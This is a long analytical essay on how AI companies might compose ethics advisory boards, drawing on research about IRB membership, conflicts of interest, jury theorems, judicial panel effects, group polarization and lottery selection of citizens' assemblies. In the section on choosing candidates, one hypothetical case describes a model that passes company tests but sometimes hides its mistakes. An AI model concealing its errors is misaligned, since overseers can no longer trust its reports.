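*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. Several described scientists and doctors dominating the discussion. One study compared nonscientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a particular community. The nonscientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the community advisers saw themselves as experts on their community. The two kinds of board may attract different people, but the job description probably matters too, because "nonscientist" defines members only by what they are not.

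There is much less evidence on whether membership rules change what boards decide. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of the question. Requiring an outsider does add a different kind of reader to the board, and the recordings suggest that this reader is useful. But nobody has shown how many studies a board would reject or improve if it had three outsiders instead of one.

### Industry ties and recusal

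Clause (d) is easier to check, because researchers can ask members whether they have ties to companies and whether they obey the rule. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed 574 board members for a 2006 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, according to HealthDay's *Industry Ties Common But Many Patients Unconcerned*. The Los Angeles Times' *Financial ties found among clinical trials* reports that in the previous year 36% had at least one financial tie to a company, such as research funding, consulting work, royalties, shares or a seat on a corporate board. Such a tie needn't matter in most reviews. For example, a consultant to a heart-drug company can fairly judge a study of sleep.

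More than 85% of respondents believed that their colleagues' industry ties didn't influence decisions. That is only mildly reassuring, because a third said their institution had no formal process for disclosing ties or didn't know of one. Three years later, Harvard Gazette's *Policies regarding IRB members’ industry contacts often lacking* (2009) reported that many academic institutions still had no clear policy on them.

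A follow-up study in 2015 found progress on disclosure. According to GAO, 20% of members who reported having conflicts did not always disclose them to the board, compared with 45% in the study ten years earlier. But GAO also reports that 32% of these members did not always leave the room, and 25% had voted on a study in which they had a conflict. *Institutional review board conflicts of interest persist, but with increased disclosure* (Bejaimal and Jiang, 2015) reports that the share who voted had not changed significantly over the decade.

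The true share may well be higher, because these members were admitting to breaking a federal rule. The figures also suggest that better disclosure doesn't automatically lead to recusal. Somebody has to compare the disclosures with the agenda and ask any member with a conflict to leave. Ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample reminded members at the start of a meeting to recuse themselves, but only one of the 11 reported checking doctors' disclosures against Open Payments, a public register of what drug and device companies pay them.

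Some conflicts would never appear in such a register. Klitzman's *Members of the Same Club* (2011), which draws on the same 46 interviews, describes members who may want to help or compete with a colleague whose study is under review. An institution that fills its board with its own staff will always have some of these conflicts.

### Boards that charge for reviews

A research institution can avoid judging its own staff by sending a study to an independent IRB, one that isn't part of any research institution. Many of these boards are businesses. According to GAO, independent boards reviewed 25% of US research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, though FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic may have held back universities and hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Two firms backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of those reviews in 2021.

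Outside review replaces pressure from an employer with pressure from a customer. Three experts told GAO that for-profit boards might approve studies more readily and quickly to keep clients happy. GAO also had some grounds for concern from its own 2009 undercover investigation, in which it approached three independent boards with plans to test a fictitious medical device. One board approved the study and later closed. The sample was small and included no university board for comparison.

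Supporters of paid boards reply that these boards are faster than institutional ones and no worse. They are very probably faster. Two independent boards told GAO that final approval took them about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions reported about 18 weeks. Four boards are a small sample, but most of the experts GAO interviewed agreed that independent boards could respond quickly, and some published articles also report that institutional boards are slower. Independent boards often meet at least weekly and can pay members for their time, whereas most institutional boards rely on unpaid staff with other jobs. Some of the extra time at universities is spent improving the design of a study, which participants might welcome.

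Neither the claim that they are "no worse" nor the claim that they are worse has such support, because researchers and regulators have no agreed measure of how well a board protects people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found that just over half of the studies it reviewed assessed boards' structures and procedures. The boards in GAO's sample mostly tracked measures such as the number of reviews, the time they took and customer satisfaction, and a board could do well on all of these while approving dangerous studies.

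GAO recommended that federal officials examine better measures, such as audits by other boards, surveys of research participants and mock studies. The officials held meetings and took advice but had not adopted a new approach when GAO closed the recommendation. Commercial boards have also been reluctant to let researchers study them. For *When IRBs Say No to Participating*, Klitzman and colleagues asked boards that review studies for several sites at once to allow interviews or observation. Nine of the 11 academic boards took part in some way, but only seven of the 30 commercial boards did, and the four largest declined.

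According to GAO, the FDA found that independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. Independent boards are only about 2% of all boards, so inspectors weren't avoiding them. But inspecting a large commercial board covers far more research than inspecting a small hospital's board. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years.

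The independent boards have some useful rules on financial conflicts of interest. Those in GAO's sample reported, for example, banning members from holding shares in the company that runs the board and keeping business-development staff out of meetings. Some experts told GAO that there is no evidence that such precautions lead to more ethical decisions, but the precautions take little effort and remove an obvious temptation.

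### What an AI company would have to write differently

Copying the IRB membership rule into an AI company's board charter could change almost nothing. OpenAI's well-being council was made up of outside experts, so it would already have met the requirement for one unaffiliated member. It might have failed the requirement for a nonscientist, because all eight original members were researchers or clinicians. OpenAI could have fixed that by adding a retired judge, who would have been one of nine members.

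The charter should therefore reserve several seats for outsiders and count them in the quorum. For a board of six unaffiliated members, at least two of them lay people, and three company employees, the charter could require five members for a meeting, including three unaffiliated members and one lay member. The employees could then never meet alone or outvote the outsiders. Members who have recused themselves shouldn't count towards these numbers, or the company could meet the quorum with people who aren't allowed to take part. With a strict quorum, illness or a boycott could hold up the board's work. Trained substitutes would solve the problem of illness, but not of a boycott.

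The rule on conflicts of interest needs a bigger change. An IRB member who consults for one drug company can leave during that company's study and come back for the next. Recusal wouldn't work on an AI company's own board, because nearly every item concerns that company and a member who owned its shares would have to miss almost all of them. The charter would have to close the unaffiliated seats to anyone who holds the company's shares or receives its research grants or consulting fees, perhaps with an exception for small holdings through a pension fund. It should also exclude recent employees, which the IRB rule doesn't do.

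Recusal still works for narrower ties, such as a friendship with the head of one product team or a consulting job with a rival that would gain from a delayed release, but members would have to disclose these ties first. There is no equivalent of Open Payments for AI companies, so the company should publish its members' declarations, update them every year and make someone other than management responsible for checking them against each agenda.

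Those declarations should also cover access to models. A researcher who depends on a company for free use of its systems or early access to a new one has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it has never paid her, because it can withdraw that access. But board members also need access to judge a model properly. The charter could give every member the same access for board work and require them to declare any access they receive for their own research.

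Lay members need pay and training. MRCT Center's *Approaches to Support IRB Members* (2022), guidance from a clinical research centre, suggests several ways to recognise members' time, including release from other duties, library access and money. Release from teaching helps a professor but not a bus driver who loses a shift to attend. A board that doesn't pay will probably end up with the retired professionals Klitzman's interviewees described. Because pay also ties members to the company, the charter should fix the fee in advance and keep it the same whatever they advise.

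Most of the community IRB members in Klitzman's study got little or no orientation, although one institution with about 220 board members had hired someone full-time to recruit and train them. Lay members of an AI company's advisory board would need to learn what the company's models can do and how staff test them, preferably from someone who doesn't work on the product under review.

Lay members' work should also suit what they know. The recordings by Lidz and colleagues suggest that a company should not ask a lay member to present a technical safety report, but could usefully ask her whether users will understand a warning. If the company wants her to speak for a group, such as parents of teenagers who use a chatbot, it should name that group in the charter and pay for her to consult its members before meetings.

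## How differing viewpoints change a group's decisions

The rules for research ethics boards cover members' professions and their ties to the institution, but not their opinions, so a company that wants disagreement on its advisory board has to select members with differing views. Disagreement makes meetings slower and less pleasant, so the company needs to know whether it improves the advice.

### Nine advisers and one question

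In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for asking several people. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right. Suppose also that one person's mistakes have no connection with anyone else's. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote then becomes more reliable as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right in a very large group.

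If nine advisers vote on whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and each is independently right 65% of the time, the chance that a majority is right is about 83%. That is the sum of the chances of exactly five correct votes (21.9%), six (27.2%), seven (21.6%), eight (10.0%) and nine (2.1%).

If all nine members always copy one shared view, the board is right only as often as that view, 65% of the time. If they copy it half the time and think independently the other half, the board is right about 74% of the time. When four members always follow a fifth, those five form a majority, so the board is again right only 65% of the time.

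People who have read the same evidence and learned the same methods tend to make the same mistakes, even if they never speak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. For example, nine advisers who all rely on one company's safety report will tend to make the same mistakes. Advisers who start from different assumptions are more likely to make different mistakes, which the others can outvote.

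Advisers with differing viewpoints still need to know something about the question. If nine advisers judge independently and each is right only 45% of the time, their majority is right about 38% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. Discussion lets members share what they know, but it also makes their judgments less independent. A board can keep some of that independence and still gain from discussion by having members write down their answers privately before they meet.

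The theorem applies to questions of fact, not to conflicts of value. Whether the model would help the amateur is a question of fact, but whether a small risk of that justifies keeping a useful product from millions of people depends partly on values. Some philosophers think questions of value have correct answers, but nobody can check which advisers have been right about them 65% of the time. Opposing values belong on a board because the people affected by its advice hold them, and the company ought to hear their objections from someone who believes them.

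### Does diversity trump ability?

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page made the bolder claim that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals on questions with correct answers. Page later called this "diversity trumps ability", and universities and political theorists have cited it widely.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation in which problem solvers search for a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height. Each solver is a list of three different numbers, such as 4, 12 and 5. A solver with those numbers checks the point four steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then tries 12 steps, then five, and repeats until none of its numbers leads to a higher point. In a team, each solver starts where the last one got stuck. The best solvers tend to have similar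 numbers, so they get stuck in the same places, while a random team has more numbers to try.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation on 1,000 different rings. Teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best solvers, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. The effect is reliable but small, at about 2%.

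Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argued was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that whenever one gets stuck below the best solution another can improve on it, and that extra copies of one solver add nothing. If there are six solvers and each can be copied without limit, fifty drawn at random will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. The best fifty out of 10,000 will almost certainly be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all six solvers with one, a comparison that doesn't apply to hiring because an employer can't hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

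Thompson, a mathematician, also reran the simulation and found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the typical random team. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness.

Grim and colleagues summarise the replies. Page showed that the error in the theorem was easy to repair, and Daniel Kuehn argued that the other objections did little to undermine political theorists' use of the result. Diverse teams that aren't chosen at random regularly beat random ones, which answers Thompson's point about randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) rejects Page's defence and offers a rival theorem in which ability trumps diversity.

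Grim and colleagues' own criticism is more useful for choosing a board. Because the heights are random, a solver that does best on one ring has no advantage on the next, so the "best" solvers are lucky rather than expert. When the researchers made neighbouring points similar in height, skill carried over between problems, and teams of experts usually beat diverse teams. Diverse teams could come out ahead again under other settings, such as a different way of working together. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that these models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

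An even bigger limitation for an ethics board is that the simulation's solvers all agree on what counts as a better solution, whereas advisers who disagree about military contracts may not. The result is a reasonable warning against hiring nine people with the same training, but it is not evidence for appointing people with opposing values to the same board.

### Judges who sit with their opponents

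Evidence about real disagreement comes from the US federal appeals courts. Three judges usually hear each case, and the courts assign them more or less at random, so researchers can compare panels almost as they would in an experiment. The researchers use the party of the president who appointed a judge as a rough measure of that judge's politics.

*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) covers 4,958 published decisions in contested areas such as affirmative action and sex discrimination. Panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result 34% of the time, and panels of three Democratic appointees did so 61% of the time. Mixed panels fell in between. In the areas where party mattered, Democratic appointees sitting with two Republican appointees cast liberal votes 45% of the time, almost the same as Republican appointees sitting with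 two Democratic appointees (44%).

Criminal appeals were an exception, since party made no difference to how judges voted. Abortion and death penalty cases were exceptions too, because party did matter but judges voted much the same way whoever sat beside them. An opponent may have little effect on people whose minds are made up, and some of an AI board's disputes could well involve such people.

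Later research covers far more cases and finds smaller effects. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) analyses about 650,000 decisions, many of them routine, and measures how often panels sided with the weaker party, such as a prisoner or an immigrant. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024, revised March 2026) measures how often panels overturned trial judges. The last column of the table gives its estimates for published cases since 2000 in which a Republican president had appointed the trial judge.

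| Panel | Liberal result in contested areas (Sunstein and colleagues) | Ruling for the weaker party (Cohen) | Trial judge overturned (Cohen and Dehejia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 15% | about 39% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 16% | about 40.5% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 17% | about 43.5% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 20% | about 48% |

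Adding one Democratic appointee to a Republican panel moved the result by one to five percentage points, while adding one Republican appointee to a Democratic panel moved it by three to 11. Cohen isn't sure why Republican appointees have more effect, but the difference suggests that giving each minority view one seat may not give each the same influence.

*Judicial Partisanship* (Cross and Tiller, 1998) examines why a lone opponent on a panel has any effect when the other two judges can outvote her. It uses cases from the appeals court in Washington between 1991 and 1995, when judges were supposed to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. When this rule went against the majority's presumed politics, panels with a judge from the other party followed it in 47 of 76 cases (62%), compared with 7 of 21 (33%) for panels without one.

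Cross and Tiller call the lone judge a whistleblower, who can expose the majority for ignoring the law and so may not need to dissent. This is a good explanation, but 21 cases are very few. If three had been decided differently, the 33% would have been 48%. There are also rival explanations. Kim (2009), in *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, argued that judges on mixed panels consider the politics of the whole court when they vote, because its members can rehear a case. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, replied that she had neglected the role of legal rules. Choi and Gulati, in *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, asked whether judges give up a dissent in return for changes to the opinion.

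If Cross and Tiller are right, a dissenter needs a specific rule to cite. Most AI advisory boards have only general principles, and it is hard to show that a majority has broken a promise to be responsible. A charter could require the board to compare each release with the company's published safety limits, so that a single member could say which limit the company had not met. That member would still have less protection than a federal judge, who is appointed for life.

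### Like-minded groups

Sunstein and colleagues think the one-party panels show group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to each other. Members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and agreement makes them more confident.

In an experiment reported in 2007, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Participants discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, even when they answered anonymously, and members of each group differed less from one another. The experiment is evidence of what goes wrong when a group has no opposing members,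 but it did not test what such members add because none of the groups were mixed.

In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017; journal version 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues compared politically mixed groups with like-minded ones, using more than 230,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They judged editors' politics by how much text each had added to articles about American liberalism or conservatism, and used software to rate the articles' quality. Articles whose editors were more politically divided tended to score higher, and the link was strongest for political articles.

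A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a political article being in a higher quality class by about 18, but one unit is the difference between a team in complete agreement and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variation among all editors of political articles was only 0.04 units. By the same estimate, a rise of that size would increase the odds by about 12%.

The discussion pages suggest why the mixed teams did well. Editors on these teams argued more but were less abusive, kept to fewer subjects, and cited Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and original research more often. James Evans, one of the researchers, says in the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds* that the site works because people can appeal to shared rules. Lone editors who tried to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group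 fared much worse, and Wikipedia often banned them.

The editors chose what to work on, so perhaps people who can tolerate opponents are simply better editors. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that teams put together at random might not do as well. A company choosing a board should look for people who hold opposing views and can work with those who disagree with them.

A group of nationalist administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for years, while the Serbian edition, in a very similar language, was not captured. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the two, reports that political division among the Serbian editors was one of that edition's strengths. Two websites can't prove much, but it makes sense that a board is harder to capture if its members don't all want the same thing.

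### Sincere dissent and the value of an ally

A company may benefit more from recruiting sincere critics than from asking a friendly member to play devil's advocate. In a 2001 experiment by Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, some people faced a person who sincerely disagreed with them, and others faced someone who had been told to disagree. Sincere dissent led people to think of more and better solutions than any of three versions of the assigned role.

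Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found something similar in 2002 with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that began with a real difference of opinion were less likely to look only for information that supported their favourite option. Appointing a devil's advocate reduced this bias less. These were short experiments that measured ideas and searches for information, so they can't show that a company would make better decisions over several years. But if a board appoints a devil's advocate because nobody disagrees, it probably has the wrong members.

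A sincere dissenter may still keep quiet if she is alone. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to judge the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many mistakes. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in 2023 with 210 people, without anyone else giving the right answer, and again found an error rate of about a third. When the questions were about political opinions, people conformed 38% of the time.

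Experienced advisers with reputations to protect may be braver than students judging the lengths of lines, but a lone dissenter on a board of nine still has nobody to second a motion or tell her that her objection makes sense. The others can attribute her view to her personality, which is harder when two people with little else in common make the same objection. If she is ill or resigns, the board loses her view.

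Two members on each side of an important dispute is therefore a sensible minimum, and with three, one can be absent without leaving another isolated. The court studies can't confirm these numbers, because two judges who agree on a panel of three are already a majority.

### Choosing the disagreements

No board can represent every opinion, but five disputes seem hard to leave out of the charter of a general board advising a large AI company.

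| Dispute | Views the board should contain |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk or present harms | Loss of control over AI and mass-casualty attacks deserve most attention; fraud, discrimination and harm to vulnerable users do |
| Speed or caution | Delay deprives people of useful technology; companies release models before they understand them |
| Military use | AI companies should help democratic governments defend themselves; they should stay out of weapons and targeting |
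| Religion and politics | Religious and secular, conservative and progressive views on what a chatbot should say about sex, death or elections |
| Region | Experience of the countries that build the models, and of those that use them but have little say in how they work |

A specialist board needs a balance of views on fewer disputes. The mathematicians who advise AI companies on publishing proofs, for example, don't need to balance views on abortion. One person can also count in several rows, so nine members can cover all five disputes with at least two on each side.

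The charter has to treat each dispute separately, because people who disagree on one often agree on another. A researcher who fears human extinction and a campaigner against biased hiring software have very different priorities, but both may want slower releases. A board of such people would often argue about risk without hearing a good case for faster releases. Anthropic's national security council has the same problem with military work.

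Choosing members to represent a region requires particular care. A Kenyan engineer who has lived in California for 20 years may know less than a teacher in Nairobi about how people there use a chatbot, and neither can represent all of Africa.

### Learning what candidates think

Whoever fills these seats has to find out what candidates believe. This becomes a loyalty test if every seat requires the same answer, or if candidates must promise how they will vote. A fair process needs people who give different answers, and leaves them free to change their minds after they join.

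Selectors can start with what candidates have published, which is harder to fake than an interview. That won't work for lay members, most of whom have published nothing. Guessing people's politics from their behaviour is also risky. Shi and colleagues compared their behaviour-based measure with the party that editors said they supported and found a correlation of only 0.35, among just 28 people.

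It is better to ask finalists for their views directly, and the selectors could do this by giving them all the same few written cases. In one case, a model has passed the company's tests, but an outside tester finds that it sometimes hides its mistakes, and a rival plans to release a similar model next week. Each finalist would say what the company should do and what evidence would change their mind. Selectors would record the position and mark the reasoning separately, so that a good argument for an unpopular answer scores well. Management shouldn't do the marking, for the same reasons that it is a poor choice to appoint members.

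These questions concern the board's work, so candidates needn't reveal how they vote or whether they pray. They can volunteer this information if they want to fill a seat meant for a particular political or religious viewpoint. European data protection law specially protects information about political opinions and religious beliefs, so a company recruiting in Europe would need legal advice even if candidates volunteer it.

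### Consensus, votes and published dissent

A board whose members disagree needs a way to reach decisions. Requiring consensus encourages members to listen to everyone, since anyone can hold up the result. In a study published in 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries. Juries that had to be unanimous talked for longer and went through the evidence more thoroughly than juries that could decide by eight or ten votes out of 12. Jurors in the minority also took less part when the jury didn't have to be unanimous.

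But consensus can hide disagreements that a company needs to know about. Members may settle on wording vague enough for everyone to sign, or give in because they are tired. Membership can also affect the outcome even when everyone agrees. About 97% of the decisions in Cohen's data were unanimous, and even among those the result depended on how many of the judges each party had appointed.

Majority voting is quicker than requiring unanimity and stops one stubborn member from blocking advice, but a majority can stop listening to the minority once it has the votes. A lopsided vote by well-informed, independent people is some evidence that they are right on a question of fact, but on a question of value it mostly reflects who is on the board.

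Published dissent partly solves this problem. When the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8–4 against a plan in 2022, the company could at least see that its advisers were divided. A written dissent also gives journalists and employees an argument to use later if the majority turns out to be wrong.

The danger is that members start writing for their supporters outside the board. Larsen and Devins (2026) worry that American judges could use separate opinions to show loyalty to a political team. Advisers who hope for media attention or their next job might be tempted to do the same.

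It seems best for members of an advisory board to record their views privately, discuss the question and try to agree, then vote if they can't. The board would publish the vote count, the reasons on both sides and the evidence that might change each side's mind. The board has little need to require unanimity, because the company can reject its advice anyway. Requiring it would also let one member block the advice, which would mostly help a company that doesn't want to hear it.

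### Views that might disqualify a member

Some people, including many Google employees in 2019, make a serious case that certain opinions should keep a person off any board. A seat gives its holder status and makes their views seem more respectable. Gay or Muslim users have little reason to accept advice from a board if one of its members thinks they deserve fewer rights, and gay or Muslim members would have to defend their own equality before they could get to the agenda. A person who rejects well-established evidence on the board's subject also makes its judgment worse, because the jury theorem works only when members are right more often than wrong.

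The case against barring people for their opinions is that whoever writes the list of forbidden views controls the board. Opinions that seem outrageous in a San Francisco office may be ordinary in much of the world where people use the company's products. If a board excludes everyone who holds conservative religious views on sex and marriage, for example, hundreds of millions of users can reasonably say that it doesn't speak for them. The company also loses the chance to hear their objections before it releases a product. More generally, a board that excludes people for being badly wrong about one subject can lose members who are very perceptive about another.

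Both sides have a point, but the second should usually win, because exclusions tend to grow and an advisory board can't impose anyone's views on the public. The grounds for exclusion should be narrow, and the company should write them into the charter before anyone proposes names. They could cover people who have harassed or threatened others, who won't work with colleagues of a particular race, sex or religion, or who want the company's products to deny some users equal treatment. These rules would exclude someone for wanting a chatbot to refuse to help gay couples, but not for holding a traditional belief about marriage.

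Opposing the company shouldn't disqualify anyone. A person who thinks nobody should build more powerful AI can still say which of two releases is more dangerous. The independent mathematicians likewise had detailed advice for companies that refused to stop testing.

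## Choosing members by lottery

Whoever decides which opinions belong on a board has some control over its advice. A lottery weakens that control, because organisers can set the rules of the draw but can't pick the people. Citizens' assemblies fill their seats by lottery, and by 2021 more than 40 organisations were running them in over 25 countries, as Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) report in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*.

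### From the invitation to the final draw

Organisers begin by inviting thousands of people at random. This is harder in countries like Germany, where each municipality keeps its own population register, so organisers first pick a sample of towns and then write to people in them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers methods for doing this with few towns. One of its rules is that a larger town in the sample should get at least as many letters as a smaller one.

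Usually only 2–5% of people invited accept, and graduates are more likely to than others. Organisers therefore ask volunteers for details such as age, sex and education, and set quotas that roughly match the population. A panel of 40 might need 19 to 21 women. A computer then draws a panel that meets all the quotas.

Suppose 10,000 people, half of them graduates, receive a letter, and 400 volunteer, of whom 280 are graduates and 120 are not. If the organisers draw 40 volunteers at random, each has a 10% chance of selection, but the panel will have about 28 graduates. If they reserve 20 seats for each group, a graduate's chance falls to 7.1% (20 in 280) and a non-graduate's rises to 16.7% (20 in 120).

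The quota gives graduates who volunteer a lower chance of a seat than other volunteers, but it gives the two groups equal chances when everyone invited is counted, including those who ignored the letter. Each group of 5,000 invited people gets 20 seats, enough for 0.4% of its members.

### When quotas interact

The arithmetic is easy with one quota, but most assemblies have several. Suppose the organisers also want 20 people from cities and 20 from elsewhere. A panel of 20 graduates from outside the cities and 20 city residents without degrees would meet both quotas. But it would exclude all city graduates, who make up 240 of the 400 volunteers.

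| Volunteers | Number | Chance if the organisers always draw that panel | Chance if they raise the lowest chances as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, city | 240 | 0% | 7.1% |
| Degree, outside cities | 40 | 50% | 7.1% |
| No degree, city | 40 | 50% | 7.1% |
| No degree, outside cities | 80 | 0% | 21.4% |

Both draws in the table satisfy the quotas, so quotas alone don't make a lottery fair. Older selection programs added people one at a time and checked only that the quotas still looked reachable. Finding any valid panel is a hard computing problem, so this was an achievement, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen.

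LEXIMIN, the algorithm that Flanigan and colleagues built, works out each person's chance of selection before it draws a panel. It starts with a short list of valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over that list, meaning the one that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Then it looks for another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it, and repeats until no panel would help. Finally, it draws one whole panel from the list.

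Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real panels to compare LEXIMIN with the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had been using. In nine of the ten, the older program gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of being selected. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The unluckiest volunteer in that pool had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older program and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. Across the ten panels, LEXIMIN gave the unluckiest volunteer between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. The volunteers with the lowest chances under the older program tended to have many characteristics that were common in the pool.

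The table also shows that LEXIMIN is open to manipulation, since a city graduate could triple her chance of selection by claiming to live in a village and have no degree. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) traces this to LEXIMIN raising low chances without regard to high ones. Capping the highest chances instead often leaves many people with no chance at all. Checking addresses is an easy partial remedy, but it is harder to prove that somebody doesn't have a degree.

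Another approach is to draw whole panels at random until one meets every quota. This is easy to understand but far too slow. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes an algorithm that gives the same result quickly. Organisers can also make the last step visible. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan's team helped turn LEXIMIN's output into 1,000 numbered panels, and lottery machines drew the three digits of the winning panel's number. Every volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels they were on. An AI company that people suspect of picking its friends would do well to copy this.

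### What quotas can't correct

Quotas correct only for the characteristics that organisers measure. Graduates who give up a weekend to discuss AI probably differ from those who don't, and reserving seats for graduates doesn't correct for that difference.

Meta's 2023 public forum on chatbots gives an idea of how large the difference can be. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,545 of them, about 9%, eventually took part. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the participants as highly representative and weights the results by age, gender and education. But 59.5% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while the Pew Research Center found four months later that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The forum's question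 was broader, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

The forum also had a control group of 1,108 people who answered the surveys without joining the discussions. This group helps show whether discussion changed people's minds, but is less useful for judging whether the participants were typical, because everyone in the control group had also said they were interested in coming.

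One remedy is a quota on attitudes. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, set one for how worried people were about climate change, so that worried people would not dominate the assembly. An AI panel could do the same with a question that national surveys already ask, such as whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI. Without such a quota, a panel may have too many enthusiasts or campaigners, and the company's critics will have good reason to doubt the panel's conclusions.

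Attitude quotas have drawbacks. People can lie about an attitude more easily than about their age, and a small change in the question's wording can change the population figure that the quota has to match. Whoever chooses the question also regains some of the control that the lottery took away. One attitude quota still seems worth having when volunteers are likely to differ from everyone else on the panel's subject, provided that someone outside the company chooses the question. A second quota on how often people use chatbots would deal with the problem in Meta's sample. Organisers shouldn't add many more, since each new quota rules out more possible panels and makes people's chances of selection more unequal.

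A lottery also needs a large panel. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, gives two reasons why assemblies are unlikely to mirror the population fully: they are small, and many people decline to take part. If a fifth of the public holds some view, a randomly drawn board of nine will have fewer than two people who hold it in 44% of draws, compared with less than 0.2% for a panel of 40. A company with nine seats should therefore deliberately choose members who disagree, and keep the lottery for a larger body.

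### Whether outsiders accept the result

Almost everyone affected by an assembly's advice had no part in producing it. Organisers hope these people will trust a panel of residents more than a panel of experts or politicians.

Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, in *How minipublics can help democracy*, argue that this happens when outsiders see the members as people like themselves. They surveyed a representative sample in Northern Ireland about an assembly on the region's constitutional future, a highly divisive subject there. People who saw the members as "like me" were more supportive of the assembly and its conclusions. The survey can't show which came first, though, because people who liked the conclusions may well have become more inclined to see the members as like themselves.

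*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland that varied whether politicians followed an assembly's recommendations. Holding an assembly could make a decision seem more legitimate, but the gain could vanish when politicians ignored the advice. Ireland is a favourable place to test this because assemblies there had preceded well-known referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion. A company with no such history might see a smaller gain, and might do better to hold no panel than to hold one and ignore its advice.

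People also judge a process by whether they like the outcome. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues at the University of Gothenburg reported on a large number of experiments about whether people accept official decisions. A fair procedure increased acceptance, but getting the decision they wanted increased it far more. If that carries over to AI companies, choosing a panel by lottery won't persuade parents who want chatbots kept out of their children's lives that the panel was right to allow chatbots. It may still help with people who don't feel strongly, who are often the majority.

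All of this assumes that people have heard of the panel. Many don't know what a citizens' assembly is, and a company's panel would be even more obscure. Participants in experiments read a description of the assembly before they judge it, so the results probably overstate how much a real panel would improve a company's reputation.

### What AI companies have done with public panels

Meta has gone furthest in copying citizens' assemblies. In 2022 it ran a pilot on climate misinformation with 257 people in five countries, and it later held a forum on bullying in virtual reality. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a speech detection tool, to people who build public virtual worlds. This is a definite product change, but only Meta knows whether it would have made it without the forum.

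The 2023 forum was about chatbots. Participants met online over a weekend for two sessions of about three hours, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. They rated 38 proposals before and after. Discussion made them somewhat more positive about AI in all four countries. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain.

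Democracy Technologies, an outlet that observed the event, reports that Meta's AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta had not agreed in advance what it would do with the results, and some participants were confused about why it was consulting them. Software moderated the discussions, prompting quiet people to speak and limiting each turn to 45 seconds. Many participants didn't realise they could end their turns early, so the groups spent a lot of time in silence.

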